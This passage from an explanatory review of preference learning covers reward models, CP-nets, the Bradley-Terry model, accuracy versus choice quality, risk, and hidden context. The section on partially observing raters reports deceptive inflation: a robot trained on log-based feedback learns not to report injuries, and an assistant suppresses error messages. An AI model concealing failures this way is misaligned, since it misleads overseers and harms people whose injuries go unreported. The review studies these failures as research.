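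Movva and colleagues then changed the labels of the LMArena examples in which voters had favoured harmful answers over refusals. Training on the corrected data improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing general performance.

### Decisions with a short list of features

Cousins and colleagues studied a problem much closer to the delivery robot's. They used data from people who had repeatedly chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each patient's description had only four or five features, such as the number of dependants and the years of life the transplant would add.

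Their model first converts each feature into points, possibly with a threshold, and then compares the totals. The points for one feature may depend on another feature, much as a variable's table in a CP-net depends on its parent, but the researchers allowed only one conditioning feature per person. They trained a separate model for each person on 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) |
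|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The best models differ little in accuracy compared with the variation between people, so the main result is that a readable model lost no accuracy. In the model of one participant, having any dependants mattered far more than how many, and extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependants. A logistic regression captured neither the threshold nor the condition, although its accuracy was just two points lower (76% against 78%). It is less certain whether people really decide this way. The model recovered the known rules of simulated decision-makers, but Cousins and colleagues say its readability still needs testing with real users.

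With a short list of features, developers can also compare a person's preferences with a set of ethical priorities. Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable proposed writing both as CP-nets and measuring the distance between them. If the distance is below a threshold, the system follows the person's preferences. Otherwise, it moves down the person's ranking until it reaches an option close enough to the ethically best one.

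Suppose a robot's user always wants it to be punctual, but the ethical priorities require it to be late if somebody is hurt. The two nets disagree on only 2 of the 12 swaps, so if the distance were the share of swaps in disagreement, the user's preferences would pass a 20% threshold. For this purpose, the measure needs to give extra weight to the disagreements that matter most.

Value-system learning models people's choices in two parts. The grounding estimates how well each option serves values such as safety and speed, and the value system gives each value a weight. If two people agree that one route is safer and another is faster but still choose differently, the model can show that they weigh safety and speed differently. A model that learned only each person's overall score for each route could not distinguish this from a disagreement about which route was safer.

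*PAL* similarly divides its model into a shared network and a small set of weights for each person. It needed only 10 comparisons to reach 92% accuracy for a new user, compared with about 55% for an earlier method. But the test was artificially simple, because the users differed only in whether they preferred long or short summaries. The weights also apply to patterns the network learns on its own, so they are harder to interpret than weights on named values.

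### Readable theories or neural scores

Neural scores have the advantage when the options are texts and comparisons are plentiful, because the network can use differences between answers that nobody has listed in advance. In the study by Movva and colleagues, the reward model's lead is a fair measure of what the readable features missed. This applies at least to subjective questions, since the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers.

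Part of that loss may be avoidable. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward model itself on features that a sparse autoencoder extracts. On RewardBench 2, the four-billion-parameter version scored 73.8%, slightly more than an ordinary Skywork model twice its size but ten points below the best model compared. A language model wrote the feature descriptions, so they may be incomplete or wrong.

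Readable methods appear to need far less data. Inverse Constitutional AI used 65 comparisons, and in that setting outperformed a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists one reward model trained on 80,000 pairs and another on more than 2.4 million. This contrast makes the written principles look more data-efficient than they are, because GPT-4o had already learned a great deal about human preferences. The kidney study is better evidence that readable models can learn from little data, since its model started with no such knowledge and learned from one person's answers.

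The strongest argument for readable theories is that people can find and correct mistakes in them. The rule that a refusal is bad is easy to spot in a list, but in a reward model it is spread across billions of parameters. An owner who deletes a preference rule can also work out exactly which rankings will disappear, whereas the effect of deleting a written principle can't be seen until the judge applies the remaining principles again.

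There is little reason to accept a score that people can't interpret for decisions such as kidney allocation, where people can agree on a few features. Written principles are not yet accurate enough to replace a general chatbot's reward model, but developers can use them to check the comparisons before training, as the corrected LMArena labels show.

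## Why an accurate theory can still lead to bad choices

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a theory predicts which of two outcomes its owner prefers. An agent that acts on the theory instead searches many possible outcomes for one that the theory ranks highly. An accurate theory can still lead the agent to a bad choice in three ways. The search may find outcomes that the theory misjudges. The agent may have to choose between risky options, and a ranking of guaranteed outcomes does not determine which risks are worth taking. Or the comparisons may fit several theories that recommend different actions.

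### Picking from the top of the ranking

Ten binary features give 1,024 possible worlds. Suppose the owner ranks all of them, and the learned theory reproduces that ranking except that it puts the worst world first. The theory orders 1,023 of the 523,776 pairs incorrectly, an error rate of about 0.2%. But an agent that can bring about any world and chooses the one the theory ranks first will choose the worst, so its regret (how far its choice falls short of the best available) is as large as possible.

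An inaccurate theory can also lead to good choices. A theory that ranks the best world first but reverses the order of the other 1,023 gets 99.8% of pairs wrong, yet the agent has no regret.

The number of pairs a theory ranks wrongly limits how bad its favourite world can be. If the favourite is really the tenth best, the theory has ranked it above nine better worlds and so made at least nine errors. A theory with E errors therefore has a favourite no worse than the (E + 1)th best. To guarantee a choice among the ten best of 1,024 worlds, the designer can allow at most nine errors, which means an accuracy above 99.998%. The required accuracy rises as features are added, because there are more worlds to rank. Moving the worst of M worlds to the top of an otherwise correct ranking misorders only 2/M of the pairs, so with enough worlds, a theory can meet any error target above zero and still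 recommend the worst one.

Few agents can reach every world. If the agent chooses from a random menu, it picks the worst world whenever the menu contains it.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the worst world |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 128 | 12.5% |
| 1,024 | 100% |

With two options, the agent's error rate equals the pairwise error rate. With k options, it can miss the best one only if it misjudges at least one of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so its chance of missing the best is at most k(k − 1)/2 times the pairwise error rate. For ten random options, a pairwise error rate below 0.022% therefore guarantees that the agent picks the best at least 99% of the time.

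The bound also requires the test pairs to resemble the pairs that matter in the agent's decisions, a condition researchers call coverage. When the agent can reach all 1,024 worlds, every decision depends on one pair: the world the owner likes best and the world the theory ranks highest. Each uniform draw has a 1 in 523,776 chance of picking that pair.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) proves a guarantee for language models that depends on coverage. The main term in its bound on the trained system's shortfall is proportional to

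√(C / n)

where n is the number of comparisons. C compares how far a candidate preference model can be wrong about the best system's answers with how far it can be wrong about the answers in the data. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this term. But if the data contain nothing like the best system's answers, C can be so large that the guarantee is worthless. The method also relies on pessimistic estimates, which give uncertain answers a low value.

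### How well accuracy predicts the trained system

Training a language model against a reward model is also a search, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark were a poor guide to the results of this training. They also found that the results were worse when the reward model and the language model were trained on different prompts, as one would expect from poor coverage.

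In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models, each with 13 different reward models. A separate reward model represented the true preferences. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They found similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers instead. The language models had at most three billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

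Their explanation is that some errors do no harm and others help. In the simplest version of their model, training raises an answer's log-weight at a rate equal to its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a robot's first attempts have these probabilities and rewards:

| Outcome | Probability | True reward | Advantage | Rate of growth |
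|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless delivery | 1% | 1 | 1.44 | 0.014 |
| Safe but late | 30% | 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.372 |
| Everything else | 69% | −1 | −0.56 | Negative |

The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre outcome grows about 26 times as fast as the best one, only because the robot already produces it more often. Once the robot is late nearly every time, it has almost nothing left to learn from, and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the stall can last arbitrarily long if the best outcome starts out rare enough.

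If the reward model wrongly gives late deliveries −1, the average reward falls to −0.98 and only the flawless delivery has a positive advantage. Training then moves straight towards it, so the less accurate reward produces a better robot sooner. The proof assumes exact gradients and a single prompt, but an experiment with instructions shows a similar effect. When one of two instructions was much easier to follow, a language model given half credit for each could learn only the easy one, while a model rewarded only for following both could learn both. In other cases, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

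Shang and colleagues also tried an accuracy measure that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answers all score below the language model's average, since training will not normally make such answers more likely. This measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but still not well. A developer who wants to know how a reward model will affect a particular system has to train that system, at least on a small scale, and look at what it does.

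### New comparisons, limits and abstention

One remedy is to update the theory as the agent's behaviour changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each action is a pair of numbers. The reward model was accurate for the agent's first actions but became less so as the agent moved away from them, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples near the agent's current behaviour restored its accuracy there. After three rounds the agent's policy was close to the best possible, while the standard method stopped improving. Reweighting works only if the data contain some relevant examples, so someone has to make new comparisons if the agent reaches outcomes the data don't cover.

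Another remedy is to search less hard. In the 1,024-world example, an agent that picks at random from the theory's top 16 gets the worst world one time in 16, and otherwise gets one of the owner's 15 favourites. However, it often misses the very best world. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a similar method for language models, which is more likely to choose higher-scoring answers but does not always choose the top one.

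A theory can also leave worlds that nobody has judged unranked, but this does not help if the agent treats unranked worlds as good. McGeachie and Doyle's maximizing utility function treats them this way, so their minimizing one is safer for an agent that searches widely, though it also undervalues good worlds. A more direct rule is to name a familiar fallback, such as waiting at the depot, and let the agent do something else only if the theory ranks the result above the fallback, and otherwise have it ask.

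### What a ranking leaves open about risk

Suppose an owner ranks three outcomes in the order A, B, C. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. An even chance of A or C is worth 5 on both scales. An agent using the first scale chooses a guaranteed B over this gamble, and an agent using the second chooses the gamble, even though both agents correctly predict all three of the owner's pairwise rankings.

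The delivery robot has the same problem. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 for safety, punctuality and an intact parcel put the eight worlds in the same order as weights of 40, 2 and 1, so all 28 pairwise comparisons together can't show which weights an owner has. Suppose the robot can either take a crowded shortcut and arrive on time, with some chance of hurting somebody, or take a detour that hurts nobody but makes it late. The shortcut gains 2 points for punctuality and loses the safety weight multiplied by the chance of injury. With a safety weight of 4, the robot takes the shortcut whenever the chance of injury is below 50%. With a weight of 40, the limit is 5%.

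This also limits what McGeachie and Doyle's utility functions can justify. Given a complete ranking, all four of their methods produce evenly spaced numbers. For the robot these could be 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, which are the scores from the weights 4, 2 and 1. If a programmer has the robot maximise the average of these numbers, it will accept an almost even chance of injuring somebody to avoid being late, even though nobody chose that level of risk. The numbers are a quick way to look up which certain outcome the theory prefers, and they should not be used in calculations with probabilities.

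In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove general results about this for agents that act over many steps and people who compare whole courses of events. If people never make a mistake, their comparisons show only how they rank the courses of events, which is not enough to find the best policy when chance affects the outcome. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives small examples in which a learned reward fits every comparison as well as possible and still leads to the wrong policy.

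People who make mistakes can reveal more about how strongly they prefer one option to another than people who never do. If they follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose the better option 73% of the time when the gap in value is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so the gap can be inferred from their error rate. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on unlimited data. It is hard to rely on in practice, because somebody who always puts safety first makes no mistakes about safety, and the data then show only that the gap is large.

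### Asking about gambles and prices

The direct solution is to ask about lotteries. The learner offers the owner a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, then changes p until the owner is indifferent. The owner with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C is indifferent at 90%, and the owner with utilities of 10, 1 and 0 is indifferent at 10%. If the learner halves the range of possible values after each answer, seven questions are enough to find the indifference point to within one percentage point.

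Such answers determine all the utilities except for their zero and unit, which do not affect any decision. Measuring each of the robot's six middle worlds against the best and the worst would take about 42 questions. If the owner's utility is additive, two break-even points are enough, one for safety against punctuality and one for punctuality against an intact parcel. This all assumes that the owner judges gambles by their average utility. An owner who dislikes unknown odds requires one of the richer models discussed earlier.

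Chatbot developers also face a gamble, because they do not know which prompt a user will send next. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe two language models that are compared on three prompts. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second gives slightly better answers to the other two, so the second wins two comparisons out of three. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each, the first model is far better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which answer won each comparison can always select the model its developer prefers.

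One proposed remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five people gave more than 25,000 such amounts, and said that each took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on which answer people preferred. Some of that advantage is expected, because only the first model was trained on payment amounts.

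With unlimited data, the method always finds the preferred model, assuming each extra dollar is worth the same to a person. The amounts were also hypothetical. Prices are useful for weighing one prompt against another, but they are a less direct guide to risk. An owner might pay ten times as much to prevent an injury as to prevent a delay, and still refuse to accept a 9% chance of injury in order to arrive on time. For a robot that will face such risks, it is better to ask people about those risks directly.

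### When several theories fit the same answers

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls it partial identifiability when several reward functions are equally plausible given the feedback. More feedback of the same kind may not decide between them. In the favourable case described in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), people see everything that happens and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Their exact choice probabilities then determine how much better one course of events is than another, and therefore the best policy. The formula gives each difference in value its own probability, so a program can calculate the difference from the probability.

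Real data fall short of this in several ways. Most data sets contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, as Whitfill and Slocum note, and one comparison is not enough to estimate a probability of 73%. Comparisons also give no information about events that could not occur in the setting where they were collected. If the robot learned in a simulator without pedestrians, its reward for hitting one could be anything.

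People's choices may also not follow the formula at all. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves what happens then. Training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair counting in proportion to how often it appears in the data. (The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.)

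Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 73% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this, because two gaps of 1 add up to a gap of 2, which would mean 88% for A over C. The best compromise depends on the mix of pairs:

| Share of comparisons | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preference | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Prediction if all three pairs are equally common | 66% | 66% | 80% |
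| Prediction if A and C are compared ten times as often as the others | 63% | 63% | 74% |

The predictions change even though nobody's preferences do. In this example A still ranks first, but if the preferences form a cycle, which option ranks first can also depend on which pair is rarest in the data.

More data do not remove this error. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the data followed the formula and by 6.6 points when they did not. The learned scores approached the same values in both cases, so someone looking only at the scores would not have detected the problem.

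The paper also proves that the formula fits exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. A developer can arrange this by taking all the winners from a strong language model and all the losers from a weak one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the strong model produces it than the weak one does. Although the formula fits perfectly, the score describes a difference between two language models, which people may or may not care about.

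Choosing better comparisons can help where data are sparse. The paper defines a measure called connectivity, which is high if any disagreement between candidate score functions that matters on the test would also show up in the data's comparisons. On a test of general instructions, connectivity was more than four times as high for SHP, a data set of human preferences, as for the safety comparisons in HH-RLHF. Reward models trained on 10,000 pairs scored 78.4% with SHP and 74.0% with HH-RLHF, even though HH-RLHF produced larger gaps between scores. Training on pairs from the same source as the test gave 82.2%. Those pairs had lower connectivity than SHP but produced larger gaps.

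### Near-certain preferences

Strong preferences ought to be the easiest to learn, but they can make a reward model's other predictions unstable. Suppose nearly everybody prefers a safe delivery with a broken parcel (110) to a complete failure (000), and nearly everybody prefers a safe delivery that is late (101) to the same failure. Nobody has compared 110 with 101. A Bradley-Terry model still has to make a prediction, which it gets from the difference between the two near-certainties. These figures follow an example by Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*:

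| 110 over 000 | 101 over 000 | Prediction for 110 over 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 67% |
| 98.01% | 98% | 50% |

The paper prints 0.96 for the first case, but its formula gives 0.995. Changing the first column by one percentage point moves the prediction from two-to-one odds in favour of 110 to either near certainty or a tie, because a tiny change in probability close to 100% corresponds to a large change in score. The score gap between 110 and 000 is 9.2 in the first row and 3.9 in the last.

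No ordinary data set could measure the first column that precisely. If people preferred 110 to 000 with a probability of 99.99%, 100 answers would be unanimous 99% of the time. If the probability were 98.01%, they would still be unanimous 13% of the time. The order in which training processes the examples could affect the prediction as much as people's answers.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the effect in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on synthetic comparisons of three animals, in which the first beat the second 99% of the time, and varied how often the second beat the third. No example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preferences, estimated from 200 questions, sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a small change in the data. Not every jump occurred where the formula predicts one, and they suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties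 in training may have contributed.

They see a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping other predictions stable. Softening the strong preferences makes sense for a general-purpose model, but in the robot's case it would shrink the gap between safety and injury, which the owner especially wants to keep. They also show that asking people to rank three or more options reduces the sensitivity, though each answer takes more effort.

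A preference theory avoids this problem. The rankings 110 ≻ 000 and 101 ≻ 000 don't entail a ranking between 110 and 101, so the theory leaves that pair unranked and the robot can ask about it. One direct answer about the pair is more useful than any number of further comparisons with 000. But the theory has no protection against wrong answers, and a single false rule can still rank a bad world first.

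### Checks before a theory guides decisions

A designer can test for these problems before the agent acts on its own:

1. Let the agent choose from realistic sets of options, without carrying out its choices, and have the owner judge each choice against the fallback. If 299 independent decisions include no bad choice, the rate of bad choices is below 1% with 95% confidence.
2. Repeat this with larger sets, such as 2, 16 and 128 options. If the theory's score for the chosen option keeps rising while the owner's approval falls, limit the search to the size at which approval was highest.
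3. Look at the theory's top-ranked outcomes one by one, including any that no training pair contained. There are only a few of them, and an error there does the most damage.
4. List the risks the agent will face and work out the highest chance of each harm that its numbers would accept. The robot's owner would probably reject a 50% chance of injury at once.
5. Train the theory several times, with different random seeds and with a few of the near-unanimous answers changed. Where the versions recommend different actions, ask the owner about those options directly. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence, because they may all lack the same data.
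6. Give the agent some choices that the theory leaves open, and confirm that it asks or uses the fallback.
7. Run the first check again whenever the agent gains new abilities or moves to a new setting, since either can bring outcomes within reach that nobody has compared.

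## Whether people can rank complete worlds

Sachdev's learner needs someone who can say which of two complete worlds is better. This is easy with three features. With twenty, there are 1,048,576 worlds, and an owner who spent ten seconds reading each description would need a year of eight-hour days. Ranking them all would take about 19 million comparisons even with an efficient sorting method, or more than 18 years of the same workdays at ten seconds per comparison.

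General rules spare the owner most of those questions, but they don't make each question easier. Two random worlds with twenty features differ in about ten of them. Suppose one of the ten is whether somebody was hurt, and the owner notices only three of the differences, at random. The owner then has a 70% chance of missing the injury, but the learner still records the answer as a judgement on it. A swap avoids this problem because its two worlds have only one difference.

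A description can specify every feature and still be incomplete. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx treats an outcome as a set of maximally specific possible worlds. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is the set of all worlds in which it stands there, and those worlds can differ in other ways. The string 101 likewise stands for every safe, late delivery of an intact parcel, whatever the reason for the delay, so an owner who ranks it has to imagine one case or average over several.

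### Differences that nobody recorded

Suppose the robot hurts somebody and then arrives late with an intact parcel. It may be late because it stopped to help or because it got lost, but the list has no feature for helping, so both cases get the string 001. The owner has a firm preference between the two, but the learner can't store it, because the pair would rank 001 above itself.

The missing feature also affects pairs that the learner can store. The robot arrives late after the injury in 001 and on time after the injury in 011. The owner prefers 001 if the robot helped, but prefers 011 if it got lost. If the robot helped in 70% of the late cases, 001 wins 70% of the comparisons. A learner that treats the other 30% as noise will learn that arriving late is better after an accident, so it will rank a robot that got lost above one that arrived on time. If the learner reports the contradiction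 instead, the designer can ask the owner what differed between the cases.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but isn't given to the learner, such as a missing feature or the rater's identity, instructions or passing mood. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on uniformly chosen pairs ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

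This can put the majority's favourite second. Suppose nobody is at home and the robot can leave the parcel at the door (A), leave it with a neighbour (B) or return it to the depot (C). Most residents (60%) rank these A, B, C. The other 40% worry about theft and rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (door) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (neighbour) | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
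| C (depot) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B (the neighbour) comes first, although 60% prefer A (the door) to B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers predicts that only 42% prefer A to B. Including the depot changes which option comes first, even though nobody prefers the depot to the neighbour. Without the depot, the door would come first because the majority prefers it to the neighbour.

The result is not obviously unfair, since the neighbour is everybody's first or second choice and the door is the last choice of 40%. But the developers never chose this voting rule, and residents can exploit it. If more than a third of those who want the door claim to prefer the depot to the neighbour, the door wins.

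The Borda count also doesn't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly and greatly harms the students who depend on the grant.

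If the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the learned order usually matches the order of average value. But comparisons alone don't always determine the order of average value. Whitfill and Slocum found the same kind of limit in choosing between language models. The learned order can be wrong even if, in every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average value.

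### Detecting hidden context

A small experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much a ranking by average value can differ from a ranking by Borda count. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to everybody. An option of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half. Every option's average value is its own number, so option 1 should rank first. But its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as option 0.45's, while options just below 0.8 score almost 0.9. The scores learned in training closely followed the Borda count.

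They address this by predicting a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects how people judge the option. They tried this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters compared half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A model trained on the combined data isn't given the instruction used for each pair.

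They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt. The last two rows use one of the method's two versions. The cautious score is a value near the bottom of the predicted range, with only a 1% chance of a lower one.

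| Training data and score | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious score, which penalises answers that one group of raters would like and the other would reject, and predicting a range did not help by itself. The other version improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%. These figures describe scoring models, so they don't measure how often a chatbot trained with one of them would give a harmful answer.

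The ranges also show how much of the variation in scores across a whole data set the answers themselves account for, and a low share is a warning sign. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Shares are informative only when compared within one version, because 0.53 can mean mixed instructions in one and a single instruction in the other.

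Recording the context while collecting the answers is much easier than accounting for it afterwards. Spreadsheet columns for the rater, the instructions and the date turn three common kinds of hidden context into features. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues is more useful for old data that lacks this information.

### Raters who see only part of the outcome

The rater may also know less than the system being judged. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses raters who see only part of what a system does and guess the rest. Suppose a robot's owner judges deliveries by the robot's log, and values a safe delivery at 4 and one with an injury at 0. If the log mentions no injury, the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot has hidden one, and so values the delivery at 3.6. A delivery with a reported injury gets 0, so training on the owner's comparisons teaches the robot not to report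 injuries.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* calls this deceptive inflation. The system looks better to the rater than the truly best system would, and the rater overestimates it by more than they would overestimate the best system. The opposite fault is overjustification, where a system gives up real performance to stop the rater from underestimating it. The paper's example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan next steps. Similarly, a robot might stop at every corner to film the empty corridor.

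Suppose a system has learned to look as good as possible, and it isn't the best one. The paper proves that it must have at least one of these faults compared with a truly best system that looks less good. (The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.) The reasoning is short:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The trained system has a higher apparent value than the best system but a lower true value, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower.

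Modelling what the rater believes sometimes corrects for this, but it can fail when different outcomes look identical to the rater. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software and can turn off error messages. A successful installation looks the same either way, so the rater's answers reveal only the average value of the two cases. A learner could then give an enormous value to success with the messages off without contradicting any of the rater's comparisons.

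The experiments used simulated raters in four small settings. Standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that was given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three of the four settings, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Knowing a real person's beliefs this precisely is far harder, although the paper also proves that small mistakes about those beliefs have little effect when no ambiguity remains.

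A designer learning a preference theory should record which features the rater could observe. If the owner never opened the parcel, their answer isn't evidence about f3. Opening a random sample of parcels takes more work than reading the log, but it gives some comparisons that the robot can't influence by writing a better log.

### Concepts the feature list lacks

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* begins with an AI system that shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is happening in an obscure country. If the snapshots don't draw attention to the genocide, the person ranks that world the same as one without it. If they include news pictures of mass graves, the person ranks that world low, but the system may learn only to keep mass killings out of the news.

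Better snapshots would not fully solve this. People care about things such as other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see, and a smiling face can hide misery. The things they care about are part of their own picture of the world and may match nothing in reality. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but a system trying to help would have nothing to act on. Wentworth thinks the hard part of learning values is finding out what in the world, if anything, such concepts refer to.

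This problem is easy to miss with the robot's feature list because every world's description already includes a value for f1. Somebody has to decide whether a bruise, a fright, or a back injury that appears the next day counts as being hurt. A partial ranking has the same problem as a complete one because the pairs it ranks still depend on what "hurt" means.

Wentworth argues from a model of an ideal reasoner and reports no experiment. He also accepts that some concepts, such as "tree", match patterns that even an alien observer would recognise. So the difficulty varies by feature. "The parcel is intact" needs little discussion, but "the robot treats people with respect" might mean something different to each owner. A quick test is to have two people fill in the features for the same 50 recorded deliveries. If they disagree about f1 in ten of them, its definition needs revising before anybody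 ranks a pair.

Asking people about hypothetical worlds does have an advantage over watching what they do, because they can answer questions about situations that none of their actions could bring about. Someone may care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, so those choices can't show it. The value generalization problem is De Font-Reaulx's name for the problem of predicting the rest of a person's values from the limited sample their choices reveal.

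### Comparing imagined situations

People seldom think about complete worlds when they choose. In *Partial preferences and models*, Stuart Armstrong considers somebody deciding whether to walk or run home. This person may think about being tired or late, but not about the GDP of Sweden. Armstrong divides the variables that describe a world into a foreground y and a background z. A partial preference for y⁺ over y⁻ then means that

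y⁺ with z is better than y⁻ with z, for every background z

This is a ceteris paribus rule. Armstrong suspected he was reinventing something and asked readers what to search for, and a reader of a later post pointed to CP-nets. Armstrong reached the same form by thinking about mental models, which is mildly encouraging, though he didn't test it on anybody.

He also requires the background to stay within a reasonable range, because a space probe about to land on the walker would change the decision. Preference rules have no such restriction. When there are many features, a short rule such as f1 ≻ ¬f1 covers far more pairs than the person who holds it has ever imagined. Most of its rankings are extrapolations, so the learner should test the rule in a few strange contexts as well as ordinary ones.

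Armstrong soon abandoned this definition because it can't express "the more people smile, the better". Such a preference ranks worlds in chains of three or more, but a single ceteris paribus rule never places a world both above one world and below another. With yes-or-no features, an owner can get round this by having one feature for "at least one person smiles", another for "at least two", and a goal for each. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* instead allows any transitive ranking, including ties. *Toy model piece #4* returns to something closer to the original idea, using a rule that turns each world into a slightly changed copy, such as one with one fewer person. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a chain.

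That last post also shows that some foregrounds can't be combined with some backgrounds. A village can't contain a trillion people, but a civilisation spread across the stars might. Bit strings, however, treat every combination of values as a world. In the smiling example, one string describes a world in which at least two people smile and nobody smiles. An owner's ranking of that world would be meaningless.

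Armstrong's approach has problems because it aims to produce a utility function. His second version spaces the worlds in each chain evenly around zero. If A, B, C and D are in order from worst to best, they get −3, −1, 1 and 3. A separate chain X, Y, Z gets −2, 0 and 2, so D scores higher than Z. A reader pointed out that splitting X into three versions, which differ only in the position of one atom, changes the second chain to −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Z now scores higher than D, although nothing important has changed. Armstrong replied that the trivial difference belongs in a separate preference with a very low weight, but yes-or-no comparisons don't provide these weights. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* reports that adding up the scores can also leave A and B tied even though the only direct comparison between them favours A. A preference theory keeps the direct comparison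 and doesn't rank worlds in unrelated chains against each other.

*Simple and composite partial preferences* suggests collecting partial preferences with brief descriptions that lead a person to imagine a situation and react to it. Some questions call for more than a reaction, such as whether ten firefighters should have gone into Notre-Dame during the fire to save a relic if there was a 10% chance that all of them would die. The answer combines views about relics, risk and duty, so one ranked pair reveals little about any of them. It is better to ask about each separately, then use the combined case to check whether the learned theory predicts the person's answer.

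### Preferences or mistakes

Sachdev assumes that the answers come from a consistent theory, yet people also choose things they don't want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. If the robot's owner always chooses the delivery without an injury, at least three explanations fit:

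- The owner wants safety and chooses well.
- The owner wants injuries and always chooses the less wanted option.
- The owner wants nothing and chooses safe deliveries out of habit.

Observing more choices can't distinguish these explanations, because all three always predict the same choice. A learner would normally pick the simplest, but the second is the first with two signs reversed, so it is about equally simple. The third may be simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language, so their results hold only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense nobody has defined exactly.

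They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they choose, which observation alone can't provide. Without them, whatever an agent does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

One objection is that physics seems to face the same problem. The laws of nature also take a long program to write down, yet scientists find them by looking for simple explanations. Showing that the sensible explanation is complicated doesn't show that the perverse ones are simpler, which the argument requires. The objection has some force against the third explanation, but much less against the second, which is almost the same length as the first.

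Another reply is to use evidence besides behaviour, such as how people picture a situation before they choose. Counting those mental pictures as preferences is itself a normative assumption, though it may be a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions that a designer could build in.

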